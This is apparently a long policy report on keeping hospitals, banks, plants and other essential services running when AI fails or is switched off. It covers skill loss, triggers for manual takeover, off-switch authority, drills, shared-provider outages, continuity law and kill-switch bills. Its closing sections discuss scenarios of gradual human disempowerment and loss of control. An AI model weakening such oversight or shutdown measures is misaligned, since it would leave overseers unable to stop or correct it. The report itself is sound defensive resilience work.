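Bauer notes that no study has measured how the share of AI errors people catch changes with how much practice they keep. Organisations could collect much of the data the models need. Repeated unaided tests would show how much skill staff have and how fast they forget. Singh and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate from cases that the AI passes back or can't process. In the claims office, a fall from 60 to 57 correct claims in a quarter with no engagement would put *γ* at about 0.11.

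Such records can't show whether the AI caused the fall. To find out, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, testing every team without the tool before and after its introduction, and separately assigning some teams to extra training. If unaided skill held steady despite less practice, their assumption about forgetting would be wrong for that task. If a little training were enough to preserve that skill, organisations could use better checkers without losing their reserve.

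Even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too few to detect the loss expected in one period, so researchers would need to combine results from many teams or wait longer between tests.

The skill equation also predicts that unaided performance will fall fastest where the AI fails least, which researchers could check across occupations. Bauer thinks the most valuable number to estimate is how much people learn from checking correct answers. An employer could help estimate this by giving some staff a full mix of cases to check and others only the AI's failures, then testing both groups without the AI.

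## Switching to manual operation, rehearsing it and switching back

Staff who can still do the work also need to know when to take over from the AI, who decides, and how to hand control back. If nobody has settled this beforehand, staff will have to work it out during the failure.

The most relevant official guidance for industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. The guidance advises operators to set thresholds for going back to systems without AI, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their existing safety and emergency procedures. It is voluntary, and operators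 have to choose the thresholds themselves.

### When to switch

Four kinds of event are worth writing down as triggers.

| Trigger | Example in a plant | Example in a lending office |
|---|---|---|
| Bad inputs | A temperature sensor sticks at one reading | Applications arrive with the income field blank |
| Unstable behaviour | Flow swings back and forth after the AI changes a valve | The approval rate doubles overnight |
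| Nearness to a safety limit | Pressure approaches the level that shuts the plant down | The backlog approaches the impact tolerance |
| An operator's doubt | The AI reports a full tank, but the gauge on its side reads half | A loan officer sees several odd refusals in a row |

People on shift must be able to spot these events without the AI. If the AI also sorts the alarms, a warning about the AI itself has to reach the screen some other way. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

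Staff don't always have to switch the AI off completely. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes milder interventions that let the automation resume later. An operator can pause the AI, take over detailed control for a while, or temporarily change its data, thresholds or rules. The operator can also put the AI in advisory mode, in which it makes recommendations but can't act on them.

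There should also be a limit on how long staff wait for a repair before switching to manual operation, because otherwise they may keep waiting. Healthcare Innovation's *Be Prepared*, on the lessons of a long hospital outage, recommends starting the fallback at a predetermined time while the IT staff keep working on the fault. The switch shouldn't depend on a diagnosis, which can be slow. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour failure in a London intensive care unit. The unit moved to paper and kept working, but staff took longer to find out what had failed because the network loss was patchy and there was no hospital-wide plan.

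### Catching silent degradation

An AI that degrades silently may not set off any of these triggers, and a hospital's usual safety reports may not reveal the problem either. The health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026) points out that patients and families are often among the first to detect harm but mostly can't see the AI tools involved in their care.

Regular tests on cases with known answers can help, but a fixed set shows only whether the model has changed. To catch a model that no longer fits a lender's customers, the tests also need recent cases that people decided without seeing the AI's answer.

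Suppose the lender keeps the earlier limit of 5 errors in 200 cases and uses fresh cases each time. The AI's chance of failing the test depends on its true error rate.

| True error rate | Chance of failing one test |
|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 81% |

Weekly tests would catch a fourfold rise in errors quickly but could easily miss a doubling for a month. Daily tests would catch a doubling sooner but would also cause about six false alarms a year. If the AI goes wrong once a year, about six out of seven alarms would be false. CISA tells operators to compare the number of false positives they expect with how often real problems occur. Testing also takes time. At 20 cases per person per day, ten people need a full day to decide 200 cases by hand, although this gives them practice.

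In the office used earlier to calculate staffing, a false alarm that stopped the AI for one day would leave 8,000 cases waiting, and they would take four days to clear. CISA warns that false alarms also distract operators and can lead them into further mistakes.

The lender could reduce false alarms by putting the AI in advisory mode after one failed test and switching it off only if it fails a second test on another 200 cases. A healthy AI would fail both tests about once in 4,000 attempts. An AI with a 4% error rate would fail both 66% of the time, so this rule is slower to catch real faults. Where a single error could kill someone, it is better to switch to manual operation before testing the AI.

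CISA suggests statistical process control for equipment that produces a steady stream of readings. This method flags values outside their normal range. It works well for sudden jumps, but a slow drift can stay inside the range for a long time. Herrmann notes that systems for predicting equipment faults often raise many false alarms when they are new. An operator who wants to raise the alarm threshold can first check whether the AI would still have warned of past pump failures.

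### Who can order the switch

When a written trigger occurs, the person running the process should be able to take control from the AI without asking anyone. The shift supervisor can then decide how long to leave the AI off. Security staff can investigate, but they shouldn't be able to veto an urgent safety decision. Liu and colleagues point out that detecting a fault is of little use if nobody has the authority to pause the system. Formal authority may not be enough, because an operator whose manager complains about a false alarm will probably hesitate next time.

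Healthcare Innovation's *Coping With a Prolonged EHR Downtime* reduces planning for an electronic health record outage to three questions: when to declare the outage, who is in charge, and how to notify everyone. A plan should also answer them for nights and weekends, when the usual managers are at home.

Someone also has to make sure an off switch exists. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some hospital IT leaders now design the switch before they launch an AI tool. A MetroHealth official told HealthLeaders that people in the field are good at turning tools on, but "we do not do a good job of turning things off". When the AI is part of a purchased product, CISA advises buyers to agree with the supplier on when they can disable it, and to keep control of the switch themselves.

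Some processes are too fast for manual operation. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give the example of balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. They accept full automation there only if the design makes it safe, with predefined limits and fallbacks. People take over only once the grid is stable.

### A hypothetical chemical plant

AI already controls some industrial equipment. For 35 days in 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI run a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The exercise below is hypothetical, so it can help readers decide what to check but not estimate how long operators would need to take over from the AI.

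Suppose that for three years an AI has chosen the settings and sorted the alarms for a high-pressure distillation column. Then it starts recommending running the column harder. The column begins to oscillate, alarms contradict each other, and the security team sees suspicious activity in the software that runs the AI. The operators declare an emergency and switch the AI off.

The operators still have their ordinary control screens, hardwired alarms, emergency stops, plant drawings and written procedures. But they have lost the display that summarised how close the column was to its limits, and the alarm list is suddenly much longer. Newer staff aren't sure what the normal settings are, and one junior operator has seen the column run without the AI only in training slides. The units before and after the column also drift out of step, because the AI used to coordinate them.

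The team had expected to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes, but during the exercise they realise it could take much longer. They first have to work out safe settings from the procedures, then agree on them with the neighbouring units. A printed sheet of normal settings and a short list of the most important alarms would save some of that time, and both take very little effort to prepare.

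Throughout the exercise, the plant's safety shutdown system stays armed. It is separate from the AI and responds to physical conditions such as high pressure or a gas leak. If the column gets too close to a limit, the system closes valves and cuts the heat, which can bring the unit to a safe state within seconds. Sharma and Pursiainen describe an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that covers the use of non-AI safety functions like this one to protect AI-controlled equipment.

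The shutdown system is designed only to stop the plant, so it can't keep production going. To make a usable product, someone has to keep adjusting feed, heat and pressure as conditions change, and coordinate the column with the units around it. Someone also has to restart production after a shutdown. If customers can wait for the product, the plant may not need a manual fallback. But if a water company needs the chemical to treat drinking water, a plant that is safe but producing nothing isn't delivering its minimum service.

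### How long staff can hold control

A plant can set a target, such as having the column stable within 30 minutes. The target should be based on how fast a fault could become dangerous, not on how fast staff think they can act. If staff can't meet it, the plant needs an automatic way to hold or stop the process in the meantime.

Staff then have to keep the service going. Some official targets for this are much longer than 72 hours. Australia wants operators of essential services to be able to run for three months while disconnected from the internet and all other systems, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*. CISA advises preparing for "weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and the American Hospital Association (2026) has recommended that hospitals follow this advice.

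These targets are about cyberattacks, but they also apply to AI that runs on a supplier's computers, because an operator that disconnects from the internet loses access to that AI at once. To meet the Australian target, a water company that relies on such an AI would need to manage without it for three months, so running without it for 72 hours would be only a first test.

### Giving the AI control again

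Before giving the AI any authority back, the organisation should find out what went wrong and fix it. Staff should test the AI on known cases and enter the decisions they made during manual operation, so that it doesn't work from out-of-date records. If the supplier has changed the model in the meantime, staff should treat it as a new one. Reconnecting equipment after a long isolation is also risky. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff may infect them through the memory sticks they use to move data.

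The AI should come back in advisory mode while people continue to run the process and compare its recommendations with their own decisions. A rule of thumb helps decide how long this should last. If the AI makes no serious errors in *n* typical cases, its serious error rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 cases in a row without a serious error. A busy office could get through that many in a day, but a plant where the AI makes ten important decisions a day would need a month.

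Staff also have to know at every moment who is in control. The interventions Herrmann describes end automatically after a set time or event, and the operator must clearly see that the automation has resumed. Automatic resumption suits a short pause, such as stopping a self-parking car while children walk past. If staff switch an AI off because they no longer trust it, it should stay off until a named person turns it back on.

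### Ways to rehearse

An organisation can rehearse a switch to manual work in several ways, and the cheaper ones leave more untested.

| Rehearsal | What it can reveal | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Missing plans, unclear authority, conflicting assumptions | A few hours of managers' time | Confidence in a plan that nobody has tried |
| Simulator | Skill, speed and response to rare faults | High to build, low to repeat | It may leave out a dependency that the real system has |
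| Partial switch-off | How fast one team really works without AI | Slower work in one place | Some errors and delay; faults shared between teams stay hidden |
| Full AI-off drill | Whether the whole service can run, including shared staff and suppliers | Months of preparation, extra staff and a backlog | Harm to customers or patients |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing one or a few may miss dependencies. The same applies to drills for AI failure, because departments that hold them separately won't discover that they are counting on the same people.

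Most of the available evidence comes from hospitals that rehearsed losing their computers. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *When Technology Fails* (2017) describes how, after an outage lasting several hours, about 250 leaders and IT specialists rehearsed another by talking through it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes a larger drill at six of its hospitals, which involved 600 participants and 30 evaluators and controllers and took more than four months to prepare.

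A cheaper approach is to visit teams where they work. Yale New Haven Health's *Epic downtime drills ensure units are ready* describes how small groups of experts visited hospital units, checked whether they were ready for an outage, and trained staff on the spot. Simulators can take staff through a whole process without involving real patients. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* describes one at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, in which seven simulated patients go from registration to payment while the records system is down.

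Planned maintenance is another chance to practise. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. Staff used backup software to issue 22 emergency prescriptions, mostly for drugs and laboratory tests, which took an average of just under 19 minutes each to carry out. This is a useful baseline for a quiet night, but it is little guide to how long prescriptions would take at a busier time, such as a Monday morning.

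### The exercise at Ulm

*Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-hour exercise in May 2022 in which Ulm University Hospital in Germany simulated 72 hours without computers. Radiology, the clinical laboratory, the pharmacy and the data centre took part directly, while the hospital's emergency managers dealt with simulated reports from other departments. Only one or two people from each area had helped plan the exercise, so the other staff did not expect it.

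The hospital couldn't switch off its network without endangering patients, so in the four participating departments the normal shift carried on as usual while a second shift worked on paper, with equipment set up as if it were disconnected. This is safer than a real switch-off but needs extra staff, and Pfenninger and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss some faults in the plan.

The hospital concluded that departments should expect their output to fall to between a third and a quarter of normal. In the office example, urgent cases make up 30% of the work, so a third of normal output would just cover them, but a quarter would not. The blood bank coped best because it still did most of its work on paper.

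The exercise also exposed faults that a discussion would probably have missed. Some buildings had poor reception for the emergency mobile phones. A planned video conference never took place because too many of the phones couldn't connect to the internet. The hospital has since improved the reception and bought new phones.

Pfenninger and colleagues think the eight months of preparation did more good than the exercise itself. Among the units they checked, the share with a written plan in case they lost their computers rose from 1.7% at the start to 86.7% by the exercise. Participants still felt unprepared. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the usefulness of the exercise at 85 but the existing preparations at 34.

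An AI-off drill should be safer than switching off a hospital's whole network. A hospital could start with one ward for one shift, with a senior doctor ready to turn the AI back on if patients are at risk. Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing with a degraded AI as well as a missing one. Organisers could plant wrong AI answers in simulated cases and see whether anyone notices and switches the AI off.

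### Running and scoring the 72-hour test

Four measurements cover most of what an organisation needs to know from a drill.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time to stable control | Minutes from the trigger until the process stays within its limits, with the time taken to decide on the switch noted separately |
| Error rate | Errors in a sample of the manual work, compared with normal work |
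| Share of minimum service delivered | Urgent cases finished on time, divided by urgent cases received |
| Share of staff who have taken part | People who have worked in a drill within the past year, by shift and role |

The share of staff who have rehearsed manual operation matters most on small shifts. If a quarter of the staff have rehearsed it and managers draw up the rota without considering this, a night shift of four people will have nobody with practice about one night in three. If half have rehearsed it, this falls to one night in sixteen. Managers can also make sure that every shift includes someone who has done it before.

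Liu and colleagues also suggest tracking near misses and how often people override the AI. Results are more useful when an organisation collects them over time. Bulson's *Electronic health record downtime responses* describes how the US health system Corewell Health used data from a year of exercises to work out what training its staff needed.

At Ulm, each hour stood for a whole day, so the exercise couldn't show how tired people would be on the third night or how large the backlog would grow. An organisation can build up to a full-length exercise in stages, starting with a few hours in one team, then a whole shift with a handover, then a day and a night. At each stage it can measure how fast people work and use the result in the staffing calculation. If people handle 15 cases a day instead of 20, the office needs 200 people on duty for its minimum service instead of 150, and it can postpone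 the longer drill until it has made up the shortfall.

To pass the full test, staff on the ordinary roster should deliver the minimum service on each of the three days, keep errors within the limit set beforehand, and take their normal rest. The organisers should avoid choosing an easy week. Healthcare Innovation's *Be Prepared* warns that many hospital plans overlook the chance of an unrelated emergency during an outage, so a later drill could add one, such as a burst pipe or a simulated road accident with several casualties.

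## Keeping essential services going when many organisations lose the same AI

A hospital could pass the 72-hour test on its own and still fail in a real outage, because neighbouring hospitals would be calling the same agency nurses. Most fallback plans assume that other organisations are working normally. That assumption is wrong when many organisations lose the same AI at once, and none of them can discover this by reading its own plan.

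### How separate plans fail together

Suppose ten hospitals each lose their AI on 1% of days, and each plans to bring in 50 temporary staff for each outage. The region's only agency has 100 people available, enough for two hospitals. If the hospitals use different AI systems that fail independently, three or more will need the agency on the same day about once in 24 years. If they all use the same system, all ten will need it on nearly four days every year, and each will get 10 people instead of 50. Each hospital has the same number of outages in both cases, so it can't see the difference in its own outage records.

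Many organisations share AI suppliers. In the survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. These shares total 168%, so many firms must use more than one provider. A second provider helps when the first fails only if the firm can move its work there and the provider has enough spare capacity.

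A backup AI provider may not have room if thousands of customers switch to it at once. For example, suppose three providers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's AI requests, and each can take on a fifth more than usual. If the largest fails, the other two can absorb only 10 of its 50 percentage points, leaving four-fifths of its requests unserved. The surge may also slow the service for their existing customers. Microsoft's email system failed in a similar way in November.

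Services' fallback plans can also send patients in a circle, even when each plan names a real alternative. A doctors' surgery that loses its AI might tell patients to ring the national advice line. The advice line, short of staff without its own AI, might send callers to the emergency department, which plans to send minor cases back to the surgery. A regional health authority could find such circles by collecting the plans and drawing an arrow from each service to its fallback.

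### Fewer people to call on

Temporary staff are hardest to find when everyone needs them, and some jobs now have fewer of them. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) reports that call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it.

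A fall of 5.3% is small, and many of the people who left could probably still do the work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs. But their new employers may have lost the same AI and need them too.

The larger problem is how much work AI has taken on. If AI handled half of all calls, call centres would need about twice their present staff on the day it failed. Rehiring everyone who has left since staffing peaked would add less than 6% to that staff. Governments could pay former workers to train for a few days a year and return in an emergency, as armies do with reservists. But even a large reserve could answer only the most urgent calls.

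### What financial authorities have warned

Financial regulators watch for shared failures because trouble at one bank spreads easily to others. In the UK, this is the job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. In the Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee judged that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability and tying firms more closely together through common technologies and providers.

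The committee had warned more specifically in July that several firms could be disrupted at once if a provider they all used were compromised or shut down as a precaution, according to UK Finance (2026), a banking trade body. A precautionary shutdown is harder to plan for than an accident, because the provider could restore the service but has decided not to.

A technical failure can turn into a financial one. Oakes, a member of the committee, said in a speech that a bank hit by an outage may be unable to make payments or hand over collateral it owes. Its customers may then lose confidence and withdraw their money. A bank's minimum service should therefore include the payments that other institutions are waiting for, even if its own customers complain more about losing other services.

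In its 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, also listed reliance on a few outside providers among the main weaknesses that AI could create in the financial system. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that a working group of outside experts expected shared technology to create common points of failure. The AI outages so far have been too short to test these warnings.

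The UK government can act on such warnings by designating a supplier as a "critical third party", which puts it under the financial regulators' direct supervision. Parliament created this power in 2023, but Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that it was still unused. The chair of parliament's Treasury Committee said she could not understand why. A minister said the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026. The EU used a similar power sooner. Its first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

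### What the law requires

Most continuity law predates the widespread use of AI. The table sets out the main rules in the UK, the EU and the United States.

| Rule | Who has to comply | What it requires | Must they be able to work without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Financial firms | Keep important services within their impact tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios | No, if another model would do |
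| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | Test continuity plans, report incidents and plan how to leave critical suppliers | No, if another supplier would do |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | Make the system robust; backup plans are optional | No |
| US health data security rule (HIPAA) | Health care organisations | Plan for emergencies that affect electronic patient records | No |
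| North American grid security standards | Electricity companies | Plan for responding to cyber incidents and recovering from them | No |
| US bank examiners' continuity handbook | Banks | Manage business continuity | No |

The UK rules and DORA come closest. As Shelby points out, both cover AI that supports a financial service, and both are in force. A bank can often comply by arranging to switch to a second model. It may also have to plan for losing both models at once, depending on what its supervisor considers "severe but plausible". Three chatbots had overlapping outages on September 3, so a supervisor could reasonably require such a plan without any new law.

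The EU AI Act is weaker on this point. Under Article 15, providers may make high-risk systems robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Even if such plans were compulsory, the duty would fall on the company that supplies the AI, and a spare copy of the software doesn't prepare a hospital's staff to work without it. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

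Article 26 of the Act requires organisations to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow its instructions. A hospital could therefore be legally required to switch off an AI, even though the law doesn't require it to be able to work without that AI.

The legal scholar Oren Perez reviewed forty laws, policies and other documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam for *The Law of Stop*. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None of them requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI, and neither do the three American continuity rules in the table. Perez did not examine the UK rules or DORA on this point, but they are consistent with the finding because they let firms choose how to stay within their tolerances.

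### Perez's four safeguards

Perez assumes that attempts to stop an AI will sometimes fail or come too late. Two language models classified 1,213 incidents of AI harm for the article, and about 80% of the incidents involved no stop. Perez therefore proposes four safeguards to limit the damage.

The most important measure is a duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service while AI is unavailable, with the minimum defined for each sector. The authority that can order an AI to stop would need a similar plan, because it may use the same AI. In a survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, 48% of the regulators used OpenAI's models.

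The proposal does not specify how long the minimum service would have to last or how anyone would check it. A 72-hour drill could settle both points for a single hospital. To make the duty work for a whole region, the regulator would also have to add up the temporary staff in every hospital's plan and compare the total with the number available. Otherwise, all ten hospitals in the earlier example could comply with the law and still run short of staff at the same time.

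Perez would also require manual stops on physical equipment that an AI controls. Anyone present should be able to use them without a password or technical knowledge. A button alone may not be enough. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed the marked stop button without pressing it. He later died. Staff need to practise pressing the button and to know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm.

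Perez suggests a delay between the instruction and its effect for actions that nobody can reverse. Stopping an AI that has just sold a customer's investments doesn't undo the sale. A bank could hold a transfer before it settles, or a company could keep deleted files recoverable for a while. Delays are especially useful in a shared failure. If a faulty update makes the same AI send wrong payments at hundreds of firms, a one-hour hold gives all of them time to cancel. The law would need exceptions for when waiting is dangerous, such as an urgent medical order.

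Finally, organisations would keep offline copies of essential records where the AI can't change them, and would test that they can restore the records from these copies. Individuals would get a right to store usable copies of their own medical and financial records in the same way. Such copies would have helped Irish hospitals in 2021. They go out of date, though, so an organisation has to decide how old a medication list can be before it is unsafe to use.

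### A kill switch with an optional backup

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, mentions backups but wouldn't guarantee them. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down. After a serious incident, such as unintended AI behaviour that kills ten people, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

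When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require ways to move dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the AI. The Secretary could decide against that requirement. The duties would also fall on the AI company, so a hospital that used the system would not have to prepare anything. An earlier version would be little use if it shared the flaw that caused the shutdown.

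The company would have to notify users as far as practicable, but only after receiving the order, and an appeal would not delay the shutdown. That makes sense if the AI is dangerous, but it also means a law requiring AI companies to install a kill switch would work better alongside one requiring essential services to prepare for a shutdown. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

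### Planning for a loss that nobody predicted

A government has to decide which fallbacks to pay for without knowing what kind of AI failure to expect. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen. The paper notes that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for how COVID-19 would spread through people without symptoms.

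One proposal is for planners to start with a wide range of scenarios and look for capabilities that would help in many of them. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they pick three yes-or-no features and write a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For each scenario, they judge whether each government capability would be useful, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do.

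Mengesha and colleagues designed the method for dangerous AI crises such as a loss of control or an AI-assisted cyberattack, but a government could also use it to plan for losing AI. The three features could be whether one provider fails or all do, whether the loss lasts hours or months, and whether the AI stops or gives wrong answers, which together make eight scenarios. A contract with a second provider would help in the four scenarios where only one provider fails. Staff who can deliver the minimum service without AI would help in all eight, but if the loss lasted months, they would need others to take over while they rested.

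The method has had only a small trial, in which the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice. They describe the resulting ranking as tentative. Government coordination came near the top under most ways of setting priorities, and a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities before a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a lead agency for each type of crisis now, which requires few resources. The agency chosen for shared AI outages could also decide which services get the temporary staff and any remaining computing capacity.

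### Cash and offline payments in Sweden

Some fallbacks work only if a whole country maintains them. A shop can train its staff to take cash, but it also needs customers who carry cash and a bank that accepts cash deposits. Such a system can decline without anyone deciding to end it, as happened in Sweden. In surveys by the Riksbank, the country's central bank, the share of people who had paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39% in 2010 to 9% in 2020. As fewer people used cash, banks and shops had less reason to handle it, which made it harder for others to use.

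Sweden acted to preserve cash before it disappeared. Since 2021, the law has required the largest banks to provide places across the country where people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit it. People may still be unable to spend the cash, because Swedish law has long allowed shops to refuse it. The Riksbank has urged parliament to require sellers of essentials such as food and medicine to accept it.

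Even a shop that accepts cash may depend on computers. In July 2021, a ransomware attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the supermarket chain Coop, which had to close most of its roughly 800 Swedish stores. Customers with banknotes could not buy food there because the shops had no way to ring it up. Cash works as a fallback only if the shop has a printed price list, a cash box and a manager willing to open without the tills.

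The Riksbank has also worked with banks and retailers on card payments without a network connection, and set July 2026 as the target for making them available for essential goods. The shop's terminal checks the card's chip and PIN, stores the payment and sends it to the bank later. Because the terminal can't check the customer's balance, someone has to bear the loss if the money isn't there, so the payments need a limit. Unlike cash, they also need electricity to run the terminal.

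Sweden took these steps to prepare for network failures, cyberattacks and war, but they would also help if banks lost their AI. A bank that lost its fraud-detection model could still let small payments through, up to a limit it had set in advance. Paper ballots are a similar fallback for elections, and Germany went back to them after a 2009 court ruling on voting machines.

Sweden's experience suggests that an old method stays usable only if someone supplies it, someone accepts it, and people use it often enough to remember how. The law can require the first two. The third is harder to ensure, since most people choose whatever is most convenient on an ordinary day.

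### Could a dependent society still switch AI off?

A society with good fallbacks could still find it hard to stop using AI in general. People might no longer know how to do the work, or those in charge might have no reason to order a stop. Researchers disagree about how likely either problem is and whether it could become permanent.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions can do well without most people's cooperation, and strikes, boycotts and protests become less effective. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want those companies restrained.

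This can happen without any AI seizing power. Each firm or government hands over work to AI because it would fall behind its rivals if it didn't, and the changes reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, which affect the laws and opinions that might have slowed its spread. By the time most people want to reverse these changes, they may have too little influence to do so.

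*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) accepts that extensive delegation to AI could erode people's control, but argues that delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent. People may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail.

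Governments can still order an AI to stop. The US directive of June 12 kept Fable 5 from some customers until July 1, but the model was too new for many to depend on it. Stopping an AI that hospitals and banks had relied on for years would be harder, because it would certainly cause immediate harm, while the harm from leaving the AI on might come later or not at all.

Loss of skill is easier to put into equations. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how a population's skill changes as it hands work to AI:

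d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

*H* is skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate. The first part of the equation is learning, which happens at speed *α* and only on work that people still do themselves. People also learn more easily when they already have some skill. The small number *ε*, set at 0.01, lets a population with no skill start learning again. The second part is forgetting, at speed *β*. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people and when others are already delegating.

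In the paper's simulations, people's average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80 on the same scale. Average skill drops to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85, and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. Better AI gives people more reason to delegate, and delegating makes them less skilled, which gives them still more reason to delegate. By the paper's measure, based on exam and programming benchmarks, GPT-4 passed 0.85 in 2023.

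When the AI is at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of the work unaided raises their remaining skill only from 0.16 to 0.31. Even requiring 40%, or two days a week, raises it only to 0.53. If the model is right, the one unaided day a month suggested earlier as a starting guess would be far too little.

Park and colleagues call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis". They say that current evidence supports the rates at which people lose skill but not a sudden collapse. Even those rates are weakly supported, because one comes from the disputed Polish colonoscopy study and another from the Turkish pupils, who were still learning. The paper also fits the equation to school test scores in 15 countries, but it uses internet access as a proxy for delegation, and many other things affect test scores.

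The claim that the loss is practically irreversible depends heavily on the learning speed, *α*. If the AI vanished and people with no remaining skill did all the work themselves, they would need about 4.6/*α* years to regain half of full skill, according to the equation. Park and colleagues estimated *α* from the school scores at 0.013 a year, which gives a recovery time of about 350 years. Yet children who start with no mathematics learn a good deal of it within ten years, because they have teachers and textbooks. The equation does not represent either separately, so its long recovery time would apply only if teachers and textbooks had disappeared too.

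Lost skills can be recovered while someone still teaches them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015 because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. The merchant marine had never stopped teaching it. Keeping a few working teachers, manuals and training places in each essential occupation may matter more for long-term recovery than keeping everyone in practice. It would not help much in the first 72 hours of an outage, when a service needs people who are already in practice.

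In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful about what institutions can do. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, there is still time to build fallbacks before essential services become fully dependent on AI.

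Slow change could also make dependence harder to notice, as in the call centre that loses a few jobs at a time. Regular drills would show whether people can still do the work, but not whether anyone in power would be willing to switch the AI off. A better sign of that willingness is whether governments make organisations maintain fallbacks that cost money in normal times, as Sweden did when it required banks to keep handling cash.

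## Proposals to limit scale and complexity

Training, drills and continuity laws are meant to prepare people to take over an AI-run system as it is. Some writers on technology and security would instead keep the system small or simple enough for people to run if they have to take over.

Applied to AI, their argument has three steps:

1. AI lets an organisation run something larger and more intricate than its staff can follow.
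2. Past some point, no training would enable those staff to take over.
3. The organisation therefore has to keep the system below that point or give up on having a fallback.

### Whether AI-built systems outgrow their staff

The best evidence comes from software companies, because they log every change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of all changes as AI-written. AI accounted for between a 1.5-fold increase and the whole doubling.

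The extra changes did not visibly lower quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise, and developers did not make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. But the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the total volume roughly tripled. Combining these figures gives a rough count for every 100 changes the company used to make.

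| Changes | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by anyone | 11 | 99 |

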